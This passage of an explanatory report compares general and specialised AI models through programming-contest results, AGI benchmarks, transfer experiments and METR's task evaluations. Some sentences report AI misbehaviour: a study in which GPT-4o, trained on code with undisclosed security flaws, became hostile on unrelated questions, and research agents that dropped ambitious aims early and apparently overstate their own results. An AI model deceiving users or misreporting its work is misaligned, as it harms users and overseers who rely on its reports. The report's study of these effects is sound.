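General models can also improve faster than a team can specialise. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares several models on contest problems. One is o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils, OpenAI built a specialised version called o1-ioi by giving o1 more reinforcement learning on programming and adding a selection procedure designed by its staff.

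The procedure split each problem into its separately scored subtasks and generated 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask. It ran the candidates on test inputs that the model had also generated and grouped programs whose outputs agreed. It then ranked the groups and chose up to 50 programs per problem to submit. A later model, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning but used no hand-designed procedure of this kind.

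OpenAI first simulated contests from the website Codeforces that took place after the models' training data ended:

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi without the selection procedure | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi with the full procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

o1-ioi competed live at the IOI, with the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the human contestants. It scored 213 out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. If it had chosen its submissions at random from its candidate solutions, it would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

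OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems, and it scored 395.64 with 50 submissions. The company generated 1,024 programs per problem and simply submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computing. During training, o3 had learned on its own to check its programs, often by writing a slow version that was easy to get right and comparing its results with those of the faster one.

The o3 run was retrospective, although OpenAI says that the contest took place after the model's training data ended and that a search found no leaked problems. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation, because o3 had far more training. Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, but o3 scored 510 points higher than the specialised version, and OpenAI announced o3 about three months after the contest.

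A team with a different kind of task may not get such help from the next general model. AI companies have good reason to train on problems like those in contests, because programs can check the solutions, but they are unlikely to train on the retailer's courier records.

### Specialising newer models

Hand-designed procedures remained useful after o3. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used one in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* to reach a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. Their procedure generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and ranked the groups, much as OpenAI's had.

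*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) measures specialisation more directly. The researchers specialised two of NVIDIA's general models, Nano and Ultra. Nano has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time, while Ultra has 550 billion and uses 55 billion. The researchers collected 22,000 contest problems, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model, wrote 1.2 million worked solutions for Nano to imitate. Nano then had reinforcement learning on 2,847 problems. Ultra had only a shorter round of imitation, with about 478,000 solutions.

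| Model | Score on IOI 2025, one sample per problem |
|---|---|
| Nano before specialisation | 21.7% |
| Nano after imitation | 46.7% |
| Nano after imitation and reinforcement learning | 48.5% |
| Ultra before specialisation | 45.5% |
| Ultra after imitation | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.3% |
| GLM-5.2, another general model | 66.0% |

Specialisation let Nano outperform a general model with 18 times as many active parameters, though Nano still scored below its teacher and GLM-5.2. Most of the gain came from the imitation stage. When Ficek and colleagues skipped it, 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised Nano's score only to 24.9%.

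Both specialised models also went through five rounds of a procedure called GenCorrect. In each round, a model writes up to 200 programs, submits ten that differ from one another, and uses the resulting scores in the next round. Nano reached 468 points and Ultra 502, both above the gold threshold of 438.3. Ultra scored higher even though it had much less of the specialised training than Nano, so a team with the resources to run a large model may do better to adapt it lightly than to train a small one intensively.

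For the 2026 contest, the researchers retrained Ultra on solutions from GLM-5.2. The system scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human contestant scored 498.27. It ran during the contest with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants, but it used up to 760 graphics processors, and the run was unofficial and not supervised by the organisers. In five later runs with the standard version of GenCorrect, the retrained model averaged 521.72, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8, so the extra contest-specific selection may have added little.

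These results show how much a specialised system can depend on general models. Ultra was a general model before the researchers adapted it, and another general model wrote its lessons. The results don't show that a specialised Ultra would beat GLM-5.2 if both used GenCorrect.

### Narrow skills that need broad training

Some narrow skills may be very hard to learn on their own. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) demonstrated this with artificial tasks in *On the creation of narrow AI*. A small neural network receives a string of zeros and ones and has to answer whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even, which requires it to learn which positions matter. Four simple tasks each depend on a different set of four positions out of 64, and a composite task depends on all 16 of those positions. Extra digits at the start of the string indicate which task applies.

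On this task, a network that takes account of only 15 of the 16 positions is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of four simple tasks and a composite task that can be solved by combining their answers. Of these networks, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, usually within 200 million. They trained another 40 on the composite task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples, though these networks had seen five times as many examples of it. The mixture probably helped because it let a network solve the simple tasks first and then combine the answers. Networks with only one hidden layer, which have less room for this two-stage calculation, learned the composite task in 19 of 40 runs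 and took much longer.

Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and don't claim that most real skills work this way. They note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. For a refund system, the simple skills would be ones like reading a date or recognising a complaint, which a general model has already learned.

A team can also train a network broadly and then prune it, removing parts such as individual neurons, to keep only the skill it wants. Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks that had learned two separate composite skills, removing the neurons that mattered least to one skill in the hope of keeping it and losing the other. The skill they wanted deteriorated quickly. A little more training could restore it, but often brought back some of the unwanted skill too. How entangled the two skills were varied between networks. The separation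 worked better when they first trained the network with a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's connections towards zero unless the wanted skill needs them.

Later experiments used more natural tasks. In recognising handwritten even digits, pruned networks needed fewer neurons and training examples to reach 97% accuracy than distilled networks or networks trained from scratch. In predicting Python code, pruning and retraining a one-billion-parameter language model also took less data than the alternatives to produce a model of a given size and quality. After enough retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant, so the method hadn't found a distinct set of neurons for Python.

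The distilled language models in that experiment started from scratch, whereas NVIDIA's Nano already had general training when it began to imitate its teacher. The experiment therefore isn't evidence against the kind of distillation used for Nano. Michaud and colleagues didn't test what else their pruned language models could do, so a team shouldn't assume that a model it has narrowed has lost its other abilities. If the refund system must never change a customer's address, the reliable way to prevent it is to give the system no tool for doing so.

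### Comprehensive AI services

A collection of narrow systems could have broad abilities. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that very capable AI could take the form of "comprehensive AI services", many systems that each perform a bounded task. One might translate text, another might design a part, and a third might test the design. Developing a new service is also a task, so the collection could extend itself to work that nobody had planned for.

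Drexler argued that people value AI for the services it provides and that no single service needs every ability, so there would be little practical reason to build one agent that pursues open-ended goals of its own. Separate services would also be safer in some respects, because developers can test each one, limit the information it receives and have independent systems check its work for faults. He didn't claim that the arrangement would be safe in general. Services could help people with bad intentions, and a group of connected services might start to behave like an agent even if nobody designed it to.

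The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that integrated agents would outperform a collection of specialised services. Many tasks are hard to split between services. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. People also use the same mental abilities for most tasks, so building them separately into each service would be wasteful. A service that coordinates all the others would itself need a broad understanding of the world, which could make it as dangerous as the agent it was meant to replace. Ngo still expected AI services to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system.

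Drexler argues in his report that a complete set of services would include one that coordinates the rest and presents them through a seamless interface, so users would get everything a well-behaved integrated agent could offer. Anyone who says an agent could do more has to argue that such a set of services is infeasible or incoherent.

This answers a doubt about what the services could do, but Ngo's main point was about efficiency. Results from programming contests partly support him. OpenAI's staff divided the problems into subtasks for o1-ioi, and o3 did better without this. Ficek and colleagues also let their models see whole problems and decide which parts to work on, and they report needing far fewer attempts per problem as a result. But their system used a separate program to select and submit solutions, and AlphaEvolve also relies on an evaluator outside the language model.

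Many companies now combine the two approaches by using one general model in several bounded roles, each with its own instructions and permissions. This avoids building the same abilities repeatedly, but it weakens one of Drexler's safeguards because copies of one model tend to share mistakes.

### Which to choose for the refund system

| | Favours a general model | Favours a specialised system |
|---|---|---|
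| Inputs | Varied or unpredictable | The same form every time |
| Data | Few examples of the task | A large archive of reliable answers |
| Rules | Change often | Stable for years |
| Volume | Low or uneven | High and steady |
| Next general model | Likely to improve on the task | Unlikely to, because its developer lacks the data |
| Where it runs | A provider's servers are acceptable | It has to work offline or respond almost instantly |

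The retailer's requests arrive as free text, and its policy changes over time. Each simple type accounts for about 2,000 requests a month, so collecting 10,000 examples of that type would take five months. An average rare type, at 20 requests a month, would take nearly 42 years. The retailer could pool the rare types, but past decisions also contain staff mistakes, so auditors would have to check a large share of them before the retailer trained a model on them.

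A cheaper model would have to recover the cost of building it. If the extra cost is *F*, specialising pays after *n* decisions when

$$n\,\big[(c_g - c_s) - L\,(e_s - e_g)\big] > F$$

*c* is the cost of running the model for one decision, *e* and *L* are again the error rate and the loss per error, and the subscripts stand for the general and specialised models. As an illustration, suppose the general model's fees are $0.10 of the system's $0.50 cost per decision, while a small model costs $0.005 per decision to run and $20,000 to build and test. If both models are equally accurate, the small one saves 9.5 cents per decision and recovers its initial cost after about 210,000 decisions. The three simple types would take nearly three years to reach that number. At $80 per error, one extra mistake in every 840 decisions would cancel the saving.

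The retailer should therefore start with a general model that has the policy in its instructions and tools for reading the order, courier and payment records. Ordinary software should do whatever doesn't need a model, such as counting days and checking for earlier refunds. The retailer can test this system on the 1,000 past requests that its auditors have settled. If the model keeps making the same kind of mistake after the instructions are clear, fine-tuning is worth trying. For the rare types of request, the same model can write a summary for staff without deciding the outcome.

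A larger business, such as a marketplace with 600,000 simple requests a month, would recover the same $20,000 in under two weeks, provided the small model made no more mistakes than the large one.

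## Aiming at open-ended general capability

Several leading AI companies want to build a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, which they usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI). There is no agreed scope or success criterion for AGI, and feedback is slow and often disputed. By contrast, a marketplace with 600,000 simple refund requests a month can calculate whether a small model will pay for itself, because it knows what the model has to do.

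### What a general target leaves open

No list covers all intellectual work, so any test must sample tasks, and the choice of sample affects the result. For its January update, METR (2026) added 73 software tasks to its suite and kept most of the old ones. The estimated doubling time of the time horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, although neither model had changed. METR attributes these shifts mainly to the new tasks and to chance. The choice of tasks would be much wider for a suite meant to represent all intellectual work.

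In a post on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) adds that its tasks are all self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months need several people to work together. It therefore warns against guessing what a model with a horizon of months or years could do.

The success criterion is just as unsettled. One system might translate a hundred languages but forget every conversation by the next day, while another remembers every conversation but works only in English. Which is more capable overall depends on how much weight each ability gets, and people who want different things from AI will weight them differently.

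Developers could look at results instead, but these have many causes. Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that METR estimated that Anthropic's internal index of model capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that increased spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it. Anthropic had METR redact some of the evidence, so outsiders can't settle the question.

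### Two measurable definitions

Some researchers have tried to define AGI in a way that can be tested. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems out of 100, with up to 10 points for each of ten abilities. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human intelligence tests.

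| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores for each ability are more useful than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, but a model that was mediocre at everything could have the same total. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. The total also depends on the choice to weight all abilities equally. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted three times as much as the other abilities, GPT-5 would score 72%.

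ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, starts from its co-founder François Chollet's paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argued that a developer can make a system skilled at almost any one task with enough data and training, so skill alone is weak evidence of general ability. He instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

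ARC Prize's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests systems in small game-like environments that come without instructions. People can solve all of the environments. A system has to discover the controls and the goal by acting, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize squares the ratio of human actions to the system's actions, so a system that takes 20 actions on a level where the human standard is 10 gets a quarter of the credit.

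The same system can meet one of these definitions much better than the other. Excellent knowledge of law and biology counts under the ten-ability definition but not on ARC-AGI-3, where a model that learns unfamiliar games quickly could do well while knowing very little else. Developers can also train directly for either definition. They could train a model on each of the ten abilities separately, or build thousands of games that resemble ARC Prize's for it to practise on. Keeping the test environments private prevents a system from memorising them, but it can't prevent practice on similar ones.

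### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The best score by a leading model on ARC-AGI-3 was about 0.5% when ARC Prize released it in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published two scores for OpenAI's new model on the same day:

| Test set-up | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Standard harness | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

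A harness is the software around a model that gives it inputs, keeps a history and carries out its actions. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material the model can draw on at one time. Over a long game, managing context well could keep a model from losing a rule it has already worked out and using more actions to find it again.

Because the score is squared, using extra actions lowers it sharply. A system that solved every level but used about 26% more actions than the human standard would score 62.7%, the same as one that matched people on roughly 63% of the levels and failed the rest.

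ARC Prize uses the standard result to compare models from different companies, but a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's own software may reasonably care more about the result with that software. The choice changes the score by 37 points, so anyone who sets human-level learning efficiency as a target has to specify which software counts as part of the system. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, while ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that the model is AGI.

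### Broad ability from a narrow objective

It may seem to follow that developers should give up on general capability and choose narrow tasks. But the broadest AI systems so far came from a very narrow one. Pretraining scores a model only on predicting the next fragment of text, and the penalty for one prediction is

$$\ell = -\log_2 p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where *w* with the subscript *t* is the fragment that came next and *p* is the probability the model had given it. If that probability was one half, the penalty is one bit, and if it was one eighth, the penalty is three bits. A computer can calculate this immediately for trillions of fragments, and nobody has to judge whether the text is any good.

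The criterion measures only how well a model predicts text, but the collection of text is extremely broad. A model predicts chess commentary better if it can keep track of the pieces, and it predicts a worked tax return better if it can add. These skills lower the penalty for poor predictions, so training encourages them without a separate test for each.

The breadth of the training text seems to have mattered a great deal. OpenAI trained GPT-1 in 2018 on about 7,000 unpublished books, and GPT-2 in 2019 on about eight million web pages. GPT-2 could make a reasonable attempt at summarising text or answering questions without training on labelled examples of either task, though it was also a much larger model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel in a February 2026 interview that reinforcement learning is developing in the same way. Developers began with mathematics contests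 and moved on to code, and he expects ability to generalise as they add many more kinds of task.

The analogy with pretraining is imperfect because reinforcement learning needs a task and a verifier for each exercise, so developers build more exercises where checking is easy. For pretraining, people had already written the text while doing almost every kind of intellectual work, and the same automatic score applied to all of it. If good judgement matters mainly in work that is hard to check, the collection of exercises will contain little of that work, however large it becomes.

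### The dispute over transfer

Whether this weakness matters depends on transfer, which is when training on some tasks improves a model's performance on tasks it didn't train on. Patel says the companies are betting that a model trained on millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of environments will learn general habits, such as persisting for weeks despite errors and ambiguity.

Supporters accept that models need enormous amounts of practice. But they argue that a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses, so what matters is how quickly the finished model learns within a single session. New employees often take six months to become productive, and a model with a large enough context could perhaps take in six months of work at once.

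Anthropic points to improvement across the skills it measures. Strong transfer would produce this, but so would training on each skill or better pretraining. To show transfer, a developer has to reveal which skills it trained and compare the model with one that didn't get that training, but companies rarely publish the list of skills or the comparison.

Ord argued in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn from in an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. A pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit however long the attempt, whereas pretraining on 100,000 fragments of text scores 100,000 predictions. He also suspects that what a model learns through reinforcement learning is less general. One bit about whether a plan worked may be more useful than many bits about the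 wording of a web page, so the ratio exaggerates the practical difference, but it helps explain why developers need so many exercises.

Patel asks whether such training would let a model give better advice than Lyndon Johnson on winning the 1948 Texas Senate race, or build SpaceX if it had $100 million in 2002. He sees a clue in Amodei's remark that a model trained at a short context length may perform worse at a longer one. Patel argues that if skills don't carry over from short tasks to long ones, they are unlikely to carry over from office exercises to starting a company. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark. He probably is, because technical problems that don't affect a model's judgement can make it worse at handling inputs longer than any it has seen.

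His other objection is harder to answer. Even if a model learns well within a session, the lessons are lost when the session ends unless the developer trains them into its parameters. Learning within a task also isn't dependable yet. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark based on a complex board game where AI systems seemed to struggle to learn from experience. That was in July, before Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, and the two benchmarks use different kinds of game.

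### Controlled experiments on transfer

Smaller experiments can isolate causes because researchers control the training. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao and colleagues collected 92,000 checkable problems in six areas and compared the effects of training on different areas. The model improved readily at mathematics, code and science when trained on other areas, but it improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when trained on them. They connect this difference to pretraining, where mathematics, code and science appear far more often.

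The training method also matters. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on mathematics alone, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating worked solutions. Reinforcement learning also improved the model in other subjects, whereas imitation often made it worse at them.

Transfer also weakens as new tasks differ more from the training tasks. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on families of mathematics problems. The models improved clearly on harder versions of the same problems, much less on problems that required combining separately learned skills, and hardly at all on problems where the familiar method failed and they needed an unconventional one.

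Models can learn to combine skills, however. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model some invented operations on strings of text, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model then solved problems that combined more than two. Its skill at combining also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations.

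Unwanted behaviour transfers too. In a January 2026 *Nature* paper, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws without telling them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code. Training didn't have this effect when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class. A developer counting on broad transfer therefore has to check for unwanted behaviour as well as the abilities it wants.

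In these experiments, training on checkable exercises transfers to other tasks, but the transfer is uneven and depends on what the model already knows. The results do not show whether it would extend to weeks of ambiguous work. Testing that would require a far larger experiment.

The retailer can measure transfer on its own requests. Suppose it leaves 50 of the 200 rare types out of training, and the error rate then falls from 15% to 8% on the types it included and from 15% to 12% on those it left out. The held-out types improved by three points and the others by seven, so about 43% of the gain carried over. The 50 types bring in about 1,000 requests a month. With that many decisions before and after training, a three-point drop is only about twice its standard error, so the retailer should collect a second month's data before relying on the result.

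### METR's evidence on messy and open-ended tasks

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues examined whether models do worse on messier tasks. They rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as irreversible mistakes, a changing environment and information the agent has to look for without being told to. After allowing for task length, each additional feature was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. But models had improved at a similar rate on the messier and the tidier tasks.

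The second result is encouraging for anyone who expects progress to carry over, although the range of tasks was narrow. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 features, and none had more than eight. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* likewise found that models' abilities varied less across the tasks in METR's suite than the author had expected. The author still believes that models' abilities are very uneven, since nearly all of these tasks are software tasks that a program can grade.

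In a November 2026 METR study, Kinniment and colleagues tested publicly available models on abilities relevant to AI research and development. The updated suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original, along with more open-ended ones. The researchers estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the seven-month doubling time METR estimated in 2025.

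Measuring how long people take becomes more expensive as tasks get longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR can estimate the times instead, as it did for most of the longest tasks in the previous suite, but if the estimates are consistently too high or too low, the time horizon will be too.

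In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both statements can be true if a design can clear the bar without being useful to METR, or if they refer to different models or designs. The improvement over the year is clearer than how good the designs are now. METR's researchers are well placed to judge what would help METR, but another organisation might want different evaluations.

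In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a collection of rated arguments called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5, and the November task is probably similar. Such a test needs trusted ratings as its correct answers. If philosophers disagree about an argument, a model can lose marks for siding with a minority that is right. A low score shows that the model disagrees with the raters more than other people do, which usually but not always means its judgement is worse.

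Matt Putz, one of the study's authors, expects that trends on tasks like these will remain difficult to establish.

### Can AI do open-ended research?

AI research is a useful test because progress in it would speed up everything else developers are trying to build. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a machine-learning technique that did as well as one in a recent human-written paper they had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The best attempts by recent models achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

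Epoch's comparison is demanding because researchers try many ideas that don't work, and Epoch compared the agents with an idea that did. Epoch has also used only one paper so far, so a different paper might give a very different percentage. According to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise", which is a good reason not to let agents report their own results.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test with a looser criterion. For two unpublished papers, the human authors wrote down the main research questions, and agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer them and write a paper. The human authors reviewed and rejected both of the agents' papers.

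The research team then spent more than 100 hours reading the agents' logs. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day. When their own AI reviewers raised problems, the agents added caveats instead of trying something else, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. That could have biased their verdict, but it wouldn't explain why the agents stopped early.

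*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) produced a more favourable result in a test with tighter limits. It gave models eight fixed research problems. Each model designed and interpreted experiments, while the same separate coding agent did the programming in every run. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two on each problem, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. A model that matches the baseline score with half the compute the expert used has a multiplier of two.

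Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did on average. The multiplier for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But when Sherburn measured the same models by their final scores, the doubling time was 14.6 months, with no break in the trend.

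Both trends can be accurate. Suppose that doubling the computing on a problem raises an expert's score by only two points. A model that scores four points higher than the expert then counts as four times as efficient. When extra computing helps so little, a modest gain in the score produces a large gain in the efficiency multiplier, so a forecast depends heavily on which measure the forecaster extends.

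Together, these results suggest that agents do better when someone else has chosen the problem and defined the score. Opus 5.5 beat the expert baseline at designing experiments under those conditions, while agents in the other two studies did badly at finding a method or deciding what was worth pursuing. The studies used different models and human standards, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the openness of the task.

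### Do benchmarks overstate real work?

Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in ordinary work, even within AI companies. At an 80% success rate, benchmarks imply time horizons of almost nine hours for OpenAI's agents and about six for Google's, which are 33 and 41 times his estimates from the companies' own data. He says the gap is growing, and that one reason to expect a gap is that test designers favour tasks a program can mark right or wrong.

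The best reply is that the two sets of figures measure task length differently, since METR times people who are new to the code and the companies probably don't. Naam accepts that this could account for as much as a factor of ten, which would reduce a 33-fold gap to 3.3-fold. He also compares the company data with horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, rather than with METR measurements of the same models. These predictions add their own error.

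His claim that the gap is growing depends on the success rate he chose. S-shaped curves through OpenAI's success rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These figures are rough, especially at 80%, which lies far outside the reported range. They suggest that agents now complete much longer tasks some of the time but have become only slightly more dependable on short ones.

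Faulty assignments could produce part of that pattern. If 15% of the tasks researchers hand over are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. In a more extreme example from METR, if 2% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, every model's measured 99% horizon is zero. Naam's figure for OpenAI already allows for faulty assignments, and he says uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't change his main conclusions.

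### Three explanations of the gap

Models may do worse on open-ended work because they lack abilities it needs. The strongest evidence is in the logs of the two research projects, where agents gave up on good ideas and ignored instructions. Those are faults in the work itself, so scoring the papers better wouldn't remove them. If this explanation is right, the gap should persist even when instructions are clear and several experts judge the work without knowing who did it.

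Noisy measurement could make the gap look larger than it is. Human task times can be wrong by a factor of ten, and reviewers can prefer their own methods. If it does, much of the gap should disappear when the same experts and models attempt the same tasks under equal conditions. Naam's 33-fold figure is the most likely to shrink, because so much of it may come from how time was measured.

Finally, open-ended ability may be improving at the same rate as checkable ability but from a lower level. If the benchmark horizon is *g* times the real one and both double every *d* months, real work lags behind by

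$$\text{delay} = d\,\log_2 g$$

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 18 months, and a 3.3-fold gap is a delay of about six. Similar trends on messier and tidier tasks support this explanation, as does the improvement in evaluation design over the past year. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and mathematics, but had grown at a similar rate. It also found much slower growth for Tesla's driver-assistance system, about 0.6 doublings a year, so growth rates can differ between domains.

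The delay grows if the benchmark horizon grows faster than the real one. Suppose the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the real one every seven months. In two years, the benchmark horizon grows about 100-fold and the real one about 11-fold, so a 33-fold gap becomes one of about 310. Two surveys a few months apart can't reliably distinguish this from equal growth, particularly if researchers change which jobs they delegate in the meantime. A company could find out whether the rates differ by keeping a fixed set of its own past projects, with the instructions and data its staff had at the time, and giving them to each new model. It would have to keep the results out of the models' training data and pay experts to judge every attempt, which would be slow and expensive for projects lasting weeks.

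## How developers rank and choose targets

Few developers can run a test like that for every target they consider, so they need an easier way to compare targets before putting much work into any of them. Several researchers have published rules for making this comparison.

### Published selection rules

*AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) discusses how Google DeepMind picks scientific problems. Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, looks for three conditions. The problem should involve searching through too many combinations to try one by one. There should be enough data to learn which combinations are plausible, or a simulator that can produce more data, and ideally both. There should also be a clear objective to maximise or minimise, such as the score in a game or the energy of a physical system.

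Protein structure barely met these conditions. Hassabis estimates that an average protein could take roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, and he describes the archive of known structures as "just about enough data" for AlphaFold. Ten years earlier, when the archive was smaller, protein structure might well have failed this test. Hassabis also considers a problem's value, and prefers problems whose solutions would open up new branches of research.

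Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017), in *What can machine learning do?*, had a different purpose, which was to identify the parts of existing jobs that suit machine learning. They listed eight criteria, applied here to the retailer's simple requests:

| Criterion | Simple refund requests |
|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | Yes, a request and its records go in and one of three actions comes out |
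| Large digital sets of examples | Partly, because past decisions include staff mistakes |
| Clear goals and feedback | Yes, now that auditors have a criterion |
| No long chains of reasoning or reliance on common sense | Mostly |
| No need to explain decisions in detail | No, because a customer who is refused will want a reason |
| Tolerance for error | Yes, up to the break-even rate |
| Little change over time | Partly, because the policy and the types of fraud change |
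| No physical skill | Yes |

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell wrote these criteria mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples paired with the right answers. They thought machine learning would do less well at tasks that need long chains of reasoning, except for games like chess and Go, where a perfect simulator can produce millions of scored examples. With reinforcement learning, models have since also come to do well at contest programming and much of mathematics.

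Their criterion about change has held up better. They point out that spam filters keep up with spammers partly because new emails arrive faster than spam changes. By that standard, the retailer could probably keep up with a new trick in lost-parcel claims, where it gets about 2,000 requests a month, but not in a rare type of request, where it gets 20.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu divides tasks more simply, into easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn ones. An easy-to-learn task, such as checking the identity of a person locked out of an account, has a reliable, observable measure of success and a simple link between actions and results. In a hard-to-learn task, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough, the right action depends on many details, and there may be no clear measure of success to learn from.

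All of these rules require a clear measure of success. Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* adds that evaluation should be fast and scalable, which is close to Wei's verifier's law. The rules differ more on complexity. Acemoglu counts a complicated link between action and outcome as an obstacle, while Hassabis wants an enormous search space because he is looking for problems where AI could beat existing methods. If there were only a few options, ordinary software could try them all. But a huge space helps only if the developer has the data and the scoring to search it.

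Tolerance for error appears only in Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's list. A team that relies on one of the other rules could choose a target that is easy to train for but too dangerous to deploy.

### The RL Feasibility Index

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses criteria like these to score every occupation in the United States. Its RL Feasibility Index, released in May 2026 and later revised, covers 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations from O\*NET, a public database of American jobs. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged each task together with its occupation, because "prepare reports" means something different for a statistical assistant than for an executive.

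The model first decided whether a task requires a physical body. If so, the task scored zero, which happened to 43.9% of them. The model then scored each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

| Dimension | What a high score means | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result | 5.2 |
| Simulability | A digital copy of the setting is cheap to make | 5.6 |
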